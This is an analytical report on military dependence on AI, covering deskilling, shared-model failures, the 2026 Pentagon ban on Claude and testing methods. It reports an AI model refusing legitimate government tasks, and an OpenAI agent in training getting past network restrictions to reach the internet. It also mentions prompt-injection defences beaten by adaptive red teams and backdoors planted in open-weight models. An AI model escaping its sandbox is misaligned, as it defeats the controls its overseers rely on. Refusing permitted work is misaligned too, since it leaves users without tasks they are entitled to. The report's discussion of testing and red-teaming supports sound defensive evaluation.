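Junior staff may be unable to do harder work if software has taken over the tasks they would have learned from. In the university study, the researchers gave the assistant only to analysts the centre's managers considered experienced, to reduce the risk that its errors would go unnoticed. All of them had worked there for at least six months, so they had learned to handle alerts without it. Student analysts stay for one to two years, so if every newcomer used the assistant from the first day, within about two years no student on the team would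 have worked without it. Even the experienced analysts quickly came to rely on it. Within four months of its introduction, one said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

Sorting alerts by hand is not necessarily the best way to learn, though. Nearly all alerts are harmless, so a recruit could work for months without seeing a real intrusion, whereas an instructor on a cyber range can stage several in a week. AI may also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, but their retrospective study covered only six doctors. A force could therefore automate junior triage and still produce capable analysts if it replaced the lost practice with exercises. It should subtract the time those exercises take from the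 time automation saves before counting how many staff it has freed.

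## What happens when many users depend on one model or one supplier?

Units that use the same model can all miss the same attack, and they can all lose the model at once in a dispute with its supplier. The evidence on shared mistakes is mostly calculation and analogy, but the supply risk has a real example. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered its forces to stop using Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, and the withdrawal took more than seven months.

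### Ten units and one attack

Suppose ten units each have a detector that misses a certain attack with probability 0.1. If their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1^10, or 1 in 10 billion. If all ten run the same model and receive the same attack, they succeed or fail together, so the chance is 1 in 10.

Most real cases lie somewhere between these two. A common-cause failure is the failure of several units at once for one shared reason. Engineers often estimate its effect by assuming that a fixed share of all failures is of this kind:

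chance that all n units miss ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that one unit misses, and b is the share of misses with a common cause. If both are a tenth, the chance that all ten units miss is about 1 in 100, which is 100 million times higher than if the misses were independent. With three units, the chance that all of them miss is already down to 1.07 per cent, and adding seven more lowers it only to 1 per cent.

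| How the units miss attacks | All ten miss | At least one misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| A tenth of misses have a common cause | about 1 in 100 | 62% |
| All ten share one model | 1 in 10 | 10% |

In every row, an average of one unit in ten misses the attack. Sharing a model does the most harm when a single alert would have warned everybody. But if ten headquarters hold copies of the same plan, an intruder needs to get into only one, and a shared model makes it less likely that the intruder will get into any of them.

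That advantage shrinks if an enemy can test attacks on the product beforehand. Suppose an intruder buys the product and tries 20 disguises on it, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 88 per cent, and any that does will also work against every other unit with the same model.

Buying different models doesn't make their mistakes independent either. The attacks that Ma and colleagues designed against one radio-fingerprinting network also misled networks of other designs. No estimate of b for military detectors seems to have been published, so a force that wants one would have to run the same attacks against all its products and count the shared misses.

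### What different products have in common

Two products with different names may use the same base model, a large general model that developers adapt for particular jobs. Defence contractors sold the US government products that included Claude or that they had built with its help, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Three days after the government banned Claude, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff, in a message quoted in the order, to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so it evidently did not have a complete list of its dependencies.

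Models can also share training data. Many research groups train modulation classifiers on RadioML2018.01A, a synthetic dataset. In the CorteXforge experiment, a network trained on this dataset performed poorly on real signals. Other networks trained on it may well have the same weakness, though the experiment tested only one design.

Models from unrelated developers will stop together if they run in the same data centre and it fails. They can also act through the same security product. The Army wants its planned response system, IRON, to send commands to products such as Microsoft Defender. A fault in Defender could then affect every unit that uses it, whichever model gave the command.

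The best-known shared failure of a security product came from an ordinary software update. On 19 July 2024, the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start normally and staff had to repair them by hand.

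The outage shows how quickly a supplier can spread a mistake to everyone who accepts its updates automatically. It is only an analogy for the failure of a learned component, because the fault lay in conventional code that read the file. The crashes were also obvious, whereas if an update caused a shared detector to miss one kind of intrusion, every console would look normal.

### How the Pentagon came to ban a model it relied on

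US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. Palantir, a data-analytics company, had built Claude into the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* described Claude as the only custom AI platform deeply integrated into classified defence networks.

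In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the whole department. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop the restrictions on its model. If it refused, he warned, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without them. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

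Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove the products from all systems and networks. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran the day after Trump's order, and US forces reportedly used Claude in the campaign.

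Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to the models on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. These agencies had probably built much less on top of the models.

### What replaced Claude, and when

OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified systems within hours of the ban, as Gold (2026) reported in *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon hours after Trump admin bans Anthropic*. But getting a working replacement took months, and in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

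A simpler project, offering ChatGPT on the department's general platform, also ran late. It was planned for early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*) but arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

The six months ended on 27 August with the transition unfinished. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said it was about 90 per cent complete. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Michael did not explain whether he was counting systems, users or hours of work.

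On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than five weeks after the deadline. Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the previous week for intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). They also described Claude as part of Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account, though they could both be right if the remaining uses were outside that platform. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as a sign that such models are "not just plug and play".

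Michael says the change has gone very well. He says people who use Maven prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and find xAI's Grok much faster than either. But he negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the risk memorandum behind the designation, and the Pentagon has published no comparison that would let outsiders check his claims. It does not appear to have published the cost of the change either. Anthropic estimates its own lost business at billions of dollars, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

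### Are a supplier's limits an operational risk?

The Pentagon argues that a supplier who restricts lawful uses of a critical tool inserts itself into the chain of command. Michael objects to a company's policy preferences being "baked into the model", because the model might then refuse soldiers a legitimate task. He also says Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. During an operation, waiting for that answer could do as much harm as an outage. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

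Anthropic replies that its limits were narrow and the supply chain risk label unlawful. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). He also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave.

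Michael's memorandum supporting the designation went beyond the argument about permitted uses and warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The California court found no evidence that it could. Once Anthropic has handed over the model, it cannot see the department's prompts or alter or shut down the deployed copy. Its two limits were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce. On 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism.

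On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges split two to one. The majority pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California court describes one such incident, in which a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

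The Pentagon's case is therefore much stronger on refusals than on sabotage. A refusal that comes from training will occur no matter who holds the copy of the model, and a commander may discover it only during an urgent task. But other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so changing supplier does not remove the need to test for refusals.

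Both rulings remain in force. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contract work, while the California ruling still limits the broader ban, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* explains. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will grant the request, because it has overturned similar decisions in three major cases since 2018.

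### Seven months with a cooperative supplier

The Pentagon depended on Claude and could not replace it within the six months it had given itself. Michael has since called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model".

Conditions for the change were also fairly good. Nobody switched Claude off, Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the transition, and at least three rival companies wanted the work. A supplier that went bankrupt or lost its data centres might give no notice.

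The case mainly concerned intelligence and analysis, and it offers no direct evidence about cyber defence or radios. A learned channel selector inside a radio might be much harder to replace than a language model, because somebody would have to test the new one on that radio's hardware. But it might be easier to replace if the radio still had an ordinary hopset.

In April, while the ban was in force, Anthropic offered a new model called Mythos for cyber defence. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it, according to news reports cited by the California court. One source told the BBC that Pentagon staff used Mythos throughout the dispute. A force may find it hard to stop using a supplier that is well ahead at a task, even after deciding to.

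### When suppliers pause or set limits together

OpenAI, a second supplier, also set limits. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its agreement with the Pentagon prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. After staff and customers protested, an OpenAI researcher announced that the company would not deploy its models to the NSA or other defence intelligence agencies "for now", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Backlash After Pentagon AI Deal*. About 100 OpenAI employees and 871 Google employees had signed a statement supporting Anthropic's position. Staff can put this kind of pressure on several suppliers at once, so the suppliers' decisions to restrict a model are not independent either.

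Safety problems can also interrupt supply. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past the company's network restrictions and reached the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI's decision to pause all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model after it has been trained. Taken literally, the pause could have stopped a cyber defence agent built on one of these models, because such an agent cannot work without tools.

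It is unclear whether the pause affected any government users, and neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon appears to have addressed this in public. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that government customers had been using the company's GPT-5.6 models since August, but OpenAI may not have counted these among its most capable. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes only a pause in training and the delay of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It also reports a wider push within the industry to slow down until safety measures catch up. A force with contracts at several companies would still have a problem if all of them paused together.

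### New versions, running costs and lost links

A supplier can change a force's capabilities by replacing a model, not only by withdrawing it. According to the California court, Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and must train a new one to replace it completely. The new model may be better on average and still fail at something the old one did well. Suppose a unit receives 10,000 alerts a day, and the new model raises the share labelled correctly from 90 to 93 per cent. It might correct 500 of the old model's errors but mislabel 200 alerts that the old model labelled correctly. Analysts would have no reason to expect those 200 errors, and if every unit changed models on the same day, they would all face these new errors at the same time.

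Keeping the old version is also risky, because its accuracy can fall as malware and network traffic change. Michael's memorandum raised a different danger, "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The court answered, correctly, that a deployed model is static and cannot change by itself.

A unit can also lose access to a model because it can no longer afford it. Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Suppose an agent reads 20,000 tokens for each of 10,000 alerts a day, at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens. That comes to $600 a day, or $18,000 a month. Without deceiving the model or breaking into anything, an enemy could raise the bill to $6,000 a day by setting off ten times as many alerts. A unit with a monthly budget of $20,000 would then run out of money on the fourth day.

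Lieutenant General Eubank gave running costs as one reason Army Cyber Command avoids commercial frontier models. The Army pays no per-token charge for models on its own hardware, but that hardware can handle only a limited number of alerts an hour, so a surge would leave some alerts waiting.

A force may also lose its connection to the model. OpenAI's classified agreement with the Pentagon is for cloud-only deployment, according to Mint's *After Trump Halts Anthropic, OpenAI Strikes Pentagon Deal For Classified AI Deployment*. This may have little effect on a headquarters with cables to a data centre, but a vehicle that connects by radio will lose the model whenever an enemy jams the link. Because the enemy can choose when to jam it, a link that is down for only 10 per cent of the time could, for example, leave the vehicle without the model during half of all intrusions.

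### Which remedies work against which failure?

No single remedy covers a lost supplier, a lost link and a shared mistake.

| Remedy | The supplier withdraws | The link fails | Every unit makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several vendors | Helps if the second model is already running | No help if all are in the cloud | Helps if the models really differ |
| Open-weight model on local hardware | Helps | Helps | No help if every unit uses the same one |
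| Escrow | Helps after a delay | No help | No help |
| Contract terms | Can buy time | Can require a local copy | Can require updates in stages |

Michael's preferred remedy is to use several vendors, partly because the leading model changes so often. Lockheed Martin, a large defence contractor, predicted in March that losing Claude would have minimal effects because it did not depend on a single language-model vendor for any of its work. This is consistent with the argument for several vendors, but it is not a measured result. The second model needs security approval and working connections to the unit's data before the first one disappears. The months between OpenAI's deal and the end of the transition show that a contract alone is not enough. The simplest way to keep a second model ready is probably to give it a share of the daily work, which means paying to test and maintain two systems.

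An agent depends on its connections to other software as much as on its model. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the lack of programming access to GenAI.mil, without which users could not build agents there. A force that lists GenAI.mil as the fallback for an agent would therefore have a replacement model but could not run the agent on it.

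An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers fitted in training, so that anyone can run and retrain it. A force that holds a copy can keep using it through a dispute, a price rise or a jammed link. But the force needs its own hardware and people who can maintain the model, who seem scarce, judging by the small team at Army Cyber Command. Open-weight models have also tended to trail the best commercial ones. The enemy can download the same weights and practise attacks on an exact copy, and the force still has to check the model for planted backdoors.

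A user can control its own copies of a model even if the weights are not published. Claude Gov was a closed model, but Anthropic could not switch off the copies it had delivered. The Pentagon lost only its permission to use them, which it had withdrawn itself.

A force that depends on one supplier can seek an escrow agreement, under which the supplier deposits a copy of its product with a third party, who releases it if the supplier goes out of business or stops supporting the product. For a learned model, the deposit would need to include the weights and the software that runs them, plus the training data if the force wants to retrain the model from scratch. Suppliers may refuse, since the weights are among their most valuable secrets. An old deposit would also lack everything the supplier had added since, so the agreement has to require a new deposit with each version.

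Contract terms cost less than a second model, and they can settle the permitted uses before a force builds anything on the product. Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 requires the "any lawful use" clause in all the department's contracts for AI services. The clause prevents disputes over permitted uses, but it reduces the choice of suppliers because those who will not accept it drop out. It also cannot make a model good at a task. If Amodei was right that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, permission to use it for that purpose would not have made it more reliable.

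More practical terms would set how much notice a supplier must give before withdrawing a model, and would let the force keep a tested version while it examines the next. They could also guarantee capacity at a set price during a crisis, when every other customer may also want more. The notice period should be as long as it takes to replace the model. Judging by the Claude case, six months is too short when other systems have been built around it.

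## What can testing show before deployment?

A force that changes supplier or accepts a new version of a model has to test the replacement before relying on it. Tests can establish an upper bound on how often a learned component fails in conditions like those of the test, but they show much less about how often it will fail when an enemy is looking for other conditions.

### What a clean result proves

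Suppose a component fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident of a limit on p, testers find the value at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a component's failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials. If the component fails once during the test, the number of trials needed rises to about 4,700, and if it fails twice, to about 6,300.

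False alarms are much easier to test than missed attacks. A network with 10 million events a day produces 300,000 harmless ones in about 43 minutes. If none of them raises an alert, the false-positive rate is probably below 1 in 100,000. A similar test of missed attacks needs thousands of attacks, each of which somebody has to stage. Officials do not appear to have said how many attacks were used to measure the 87 per cent success rate of Panoptic Junction, the Army's monitoring tool. If there were 100, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 79 to 92 per cent. With 1,000, the range would narrow to 85 to 89 per cent.

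The trials also have to be independent. A tester might reach 3,000 trials by running 100 small variations on each of 30 attacks. If the variations on each attack all succeed or fail together, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the true failure rate could be nearly 10 per cent.

### When an enemy chooses the conditions

The 3/n limit assumes that the trials represent the conditions of use. Suppose a radio's channel selector fails half the time under one kind of jamming and never fails otherwise. If that jamming makes up 1 per cent of the trials, the average failure rate is 0.5 per cent, which is correct for that mix of conditions. But an enemy who discovers the weakness will use that jamming at every opportunity, and the failure rate in battle will approach 50 per cent.

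Testing on random inputs is unlikely to reveal rare weaknesses. If a classifier mishandles one input in a million, a test on 3,000 random inputs will miss the fault 99.7 per cent of the time, but an attacker who finds that input can use it in every attack.

More random trials reveal little about how a system will perform against an adversary. Testers can instead search for the worst case, as a red team does. Each successful attack proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed search proves little. A mathematical guarantee does set a limit on how bad the worst case can be, but only for small changes to an input.

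### Holding back receivers, sites and dates

The easiest test is to withhold part of the recorded data from training and run the model on it. If developers choose that part at random, the training and test data come from the same receivers, places and days, so the model can score well by recognising them. A stricter test withholds all the data from one receiver, site or date. For an intrusion detector, the withheld dates should come after the training data, because training on December's malware inflates the model's score on November's.

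Splits like these exposed many of the radio failures described earlier, including the collapse of fingerprinting models when the receiver changed. The CorteXforge experiment kept one of its four receivers for the final test, but Joly and colleagues caution that this did not test the model in an unfamiliar place.

If each receiver supplied a quarter of the data, the final test used about 740,000 recordings, but they all came through one receiver. The test is therefore only a single trial of how the model would perform on a new receiver. Even if a model worked on all 20 withheld receivers, it could still fail on as many as 14 per cent of all receivers of that type. The same arithmetic applies to sites and dates, and few research groups have recorded signals at 20 sites.

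Testing a model on old data, however the data is split, cannot show how an enemy will respond to the model or how the model will handle equipment that nobody has recorded.

### Cyber ranges

On a cyber range, testers can run real attacks against physical or virtual computers, which is slower than using a simulator but closer to a working network. CybORG, the software behind the CAGE challenges, was designed for both kinds of test. Shaikh and colleagues say it combines a fast simulation for training with a more realistic mode that runs on virtual machines.

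Ranges are good at revealing side effects that a simulator's designers did not think to program in, such as the damage that defending agents and Microsoft Defender did by deleting or disabling administrators' accounts.

Simulators are still useful for comparing designs. Shaikh and colleagues cite a study by Castro and colleagues in which teams of language-model defenders averaged −2,547 points in CAGE Challenge 4, compared with −493 for teams trained by reinforcement learning. A force about to replace one kind of agent with the other would want to know about this difference, although newer language models may do better.

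Time limits what testers can show on a range. At 25 minutes per trial, roughly the pace of the virtual network that Wolk and colleagues cited, 3,000 trials would take 52 days on one copy of the network. Ranges also usually rely on scripts to imitate ordinary users, and testers can only run attacks they know about. A detector might pass every trial and then repeatedly raise false alerts at a deployed headquarters because a logistics unit uses old software that nobody installed on the range.

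### Radio testbeds and channel emulators

In a radio testbed, real transmitters send signals through the air to real receivers under controlled conditions. CorteXlab, the French testbed that Joly and colleagues used, has 40 software-defined radios spaced 1.8 metres apart in a shielded room. A scenario file sets when each radio transmits, on what frequency and with what power. Some of the radios share a clock, so several transmissions can overlap at precisely planned times. Researchers can test different classifiers against the same interference.

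Research on crafted disturbances has relied mostly on stored data, but a testbed could try them with real transmissions. In a room like CorteXlab, one radio could transmit the disturbance while another sent the signal, so the test would include the timing errors and phase shifts that an attacker has to overcome.

However, distances in a room are short. CorteXforge recorded 16.7 million samples a second, so a reflection that travels 15 metres further than the direct signal arrives less than one sample late. A reflection off a hillside that travels 1.5 kilometres further arrives about 83 samples late and can overlap with a different part of the message. A classifier used only in the room has not processed reflections that arrive this late.

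A channel emulator can reproduce such delays. It connects radios by cable or in software and applies a calculated delay, fading and Doppler shift to every signal. Testers can simulate a distance of 20 kilometres between two radios on one bench and run the same simulated journey a thousand times. The emulator that DARPA built for its Spectrum Collaboration Challenge did this for many radios at once. But emulators apply only the effects that engineers have modelled, so a model trained and tested on the same emulator may fail outdoors in the same way as one trained on synthetic data. Outdoor trials are therefore still necessary, although they are the hardest to repeat.

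### Red teams that adapt

An enemy may capture or buy a copy of a learned component, so its owner should let a red team study the defence, watch how it responds and change the attack accordingly. Many defences with good earlier results have failed such tests, including the eight prompt-injection defences that Zhan and colleagues beat.

A defence tested against a weak red team looks stronger than it is. If Shaikh and colleagues had tested only their reinforcement-learning attacker, which never took over a machine, they might have approved a defender that their combined attacker beat in every game.

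The rewards given to the red team also affect what it finds. Shaikh and colleagues gave their attacker 0.5 points for scanning a machine, 5 for breaking into it and 5 for disrupting it, with a bonus of 8 for its first break-in on a defended part of the network. Small rewards of this kind help an attacker learn a long sequence of steps. But with the bonus, that first break-in earned 13 points and a disruption only 5, so the scoring favoured getting in over doing damage. The attacker also received the opposite of the defender's score, which partly corrects for this, but a commander who mainly fears an outage would still want different rewards.

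A red-team report is of little use unless it records which attacks the team tried, how much the team knew about the defence and how long it worked. If a team had only two days and no access to the model, its failure to find a successful attack is very weak evidence that the system is secure.

### A guarantee from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is the best-known way to obtain a mathematical guarantee for a large neural network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard version in 2019. Applied to a radio signal, it works as follows:

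1. Make many copies of the received signal, perhaps 1,000, and add different random noise to each. The noise has standard deviation σ.
2. Let the classifier label every copy.
3. Report the label with the most votes.
4. Calculate a cautious lower limit, q, on the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this label.
5. Calculate the certified radius R, within which the vote cannot change:

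R = σΦ⁻¹(q)

Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the average, that has a share q of the values below it. It is zero at q = 0.5, so a narrow majority gives almost no protection.

The guarantee holds because an attacker can only move the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the disturbance is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most copies in the new cloud could just as easily have come from the old one. In the worst case, a disturbance of size D reduces the winning share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − D/σ), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a share. The share stays above one half as long as D is smaller than R.

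The size of a disturbance here is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Its square is proportional to the disturbance's total energy, which allows a comparison with a jammer. In this example, the recording has 128 IQ samples, or 256 numbers, and the classifier is assumed to still work when the added noise has a tenth of the signal's power. The table assumes that every copy gets the same label, which is the best possible result. By the 3/n rule, even if 1,000 copies all get the same label, up to 0.3 per cent of all possible copies could still get a different one.

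| Noisy copies | Cautious share of votes, q | Certified radius | Largest certified disturbance, as a share of the signal's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 2.75σ | about 1/340 |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 3.43σ | about 1/220 |
| 100,000 | 99.997% | 4.01σ | about 1/160 |

With 1,000 copies, the guarantee covers jamming that reaches the receiver with up to about 1/340 of the wanted signal's power. In open space, a jammer with the same transmitter as the sender would have to be about 18 times further from the receiver to stay within that power limit, or about 37 kilometres away if the sender were 2 kilometres away. Using 100 times as many copies only about doubles the power limit. A classifier that takes a millisecond per copy would then need 100 seconds to label one signal, unless it can process many copies at once.

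Longer recordings make the comparison worse because the noise adds energy to every number, while the certified radius does not grow with the recording's length. With 1,024 samples, 1,000 copies would certify robustness to a disturbance of only about 1/2,700 of the signal's power.

Randomised smoothing can still be useful against an attacker who must stay hidden, since a disturbance too weak to notice may fall inside the radius. But the guarantees are small even on photographs, where researchers have studied the method most. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, for a radius of 0.5. Changing one colour value of a single pixel by half its range is enough to reach that limit.

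The guarantee is only that the label will stay the same. If the classifier is wrong about the original signal, the method certifies the wrong label. It also gives little protection against an unfamiliar receiver or a strong reflection, which can change a signal by far more than the radius. In network defence, this kind of distance often means little, because an intruder can append a megabyte of unused data to a program without affecting what it does.

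### GARD, SABER and other test programmes

DARPA funded much of the early work on testing models against attack. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) sought defences that work against broad classes of attack. DARPA's *GARD* describes most existing defences as effective only against particular attacks. The programme produced Armory, a virtual testbed for comparing defences, and supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences. According to DARPA (2021), Armory lets researchers alter a scenario and check whether a defence gives repeatable results. The programme also produced a dataset of printed patches that confuse object detectors, and a set of deliberately simple defences for testers to practise on.

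These tools make tests easier to repeat, but Armory runs known attacks, so passing its tests does not replace testing by a red team that adapts its attacks. DARPA's summary lists the tools but does not report how much more robust any military system became. In March 2024, a senior official said the agency had transferred the programme's defensive technology to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024).

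That office sponsors the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a collection of open-source test tools with a common interface. Testers can use them to look for flaws in a dataset, simulate blur or bad weather, and run attacks on a model. The tools are mainly for image classifiers and object detectors. A team testing a radio model could adapt some of them to spectrograms, because spectrograms are images, but it would have to write its own tests for fading or frequency errors. The office does not appear to have published results for a fielded system.

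DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), starts from the premise that researchers have demonstrated attacks on AI mainly in controlled conditions. DARPA's *SABER* concludes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The agency wants to build a model red team that can attack complete systems in realistic exercises. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a single 24-month phase.

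The plan has four stages, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. After four months of planning, the teams spend nine months on four exercises with unmanned ground vehicles. They then repeat the process with drones and write down the methods that worked. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager and a co-author of the CAGE 4 red-team study, told the magazine that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An attacker may also interfere with the sensors, data links or surroundings.

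DARPA's SABER programme is unlikely to show much about network defence or radios. It tests vehicles, and *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models. Army Cyber Command's agents would probably fall outside its scope, although US Cyber Command is one of the programme's partners.

The programme is also still running. BAE Systems, a defence contractor, received $3.9 million, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May 2026. Kitware's work should therefore run until about spring 2028, and DARPA does not appear to have published any results yet.

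Britain and NATO have published less. Researchers can compare defensive agents in the simulator from Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, but it has the same limits as other simulators. The British-supported BladeSEI radar recordings would allow harder tests than White and colleagues have reported so far. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia organises Locked Shields, a yearly exercise in which national teams defend networks on a cyber range. The exercise tests people and their tools together, and the public results do not show what any learned component contributed.

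### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether the tests of major US weapons were good enough, and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Military Times (2025) reports that it had 94 people before the order, so the order cut it by about half. Critics put the cut at 74 per cent, which is close to the fall in authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, but some of the 126 were empty. Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and in his memo he projected savings of $300 million a year.

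*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The testing office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended.

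Staff reported gaps in their electronic warfare expertise, which is the most worrying detail for radios and jammers. Network defence may have fared better, because the office set up a new cyber unit and staffed it faster than most others. The auditors found a greater risk of "undocumented shortfalls" in fielded weapons, but no confirmed case of one.

Many learned components might not have reached the office even without the cuts. In February 2026, its list included only 15 of roughly 110 projects on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route. A ten-person project to build an agent inside Army Cyber Command is even smaller than these. The cuts probably matter more for large radio and electronic-warfare programmes, where a learned component may be one part among hundreds.

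By the end of July 2026, the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. A defence official said they were removed because adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but the removal makes it harder for independent experts to notice a poor test. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, both Democrats in Congress, argue that the law requires an unclassified version of the reports.

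Congress's defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. The office's staffing had already recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. As of May 2026, however, the office had not submitted a report Congress had ordered on the effects of the reorganisation.

Hegseth has defended the wider change as accepting more risk in purchasing to reduce risk in operations. This argument has some merit for learned components, because a detector that spends two years in testing may be out of date when it arrives. It would be stronger if the Pentagon were replacing slow tests with smaller, more frequent ones. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for changing the Pentagon's test policies, including iterative test plans supported by digital copies of a system. GAO reports that the Pentagon fully agreed with seven of them, but the letter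 from Warren and Norcross says it had acted on none by August 2026.

### Testing a model that changes every week

A retrained model is a new model, so its predecessor's 3,000 clean trials do not count towards its own limit. If each trial takes 25 minutes, repeating them all within a week would need eight copies of the range running day and night. Testers could give the new version some credit for the old results, but that would assume the two versions behave similarly, which testing still has to establish.

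Testers do not have to repeat every test when a model's weights change. New weights can change any result that depends on the model's judgement, so testers need to rerun the withheld data and the recorded attacks, and recompute any certified radius. Most of this can be automated. Testers should give the old and new versions the same cases and read the ones that only the new version gets wrong, since a better average can hide new mistakes. Tests of permissions, the off switch and the recovery procedure can wait until somebody changes those parts. A human red team might return every few months, and after any major design change.

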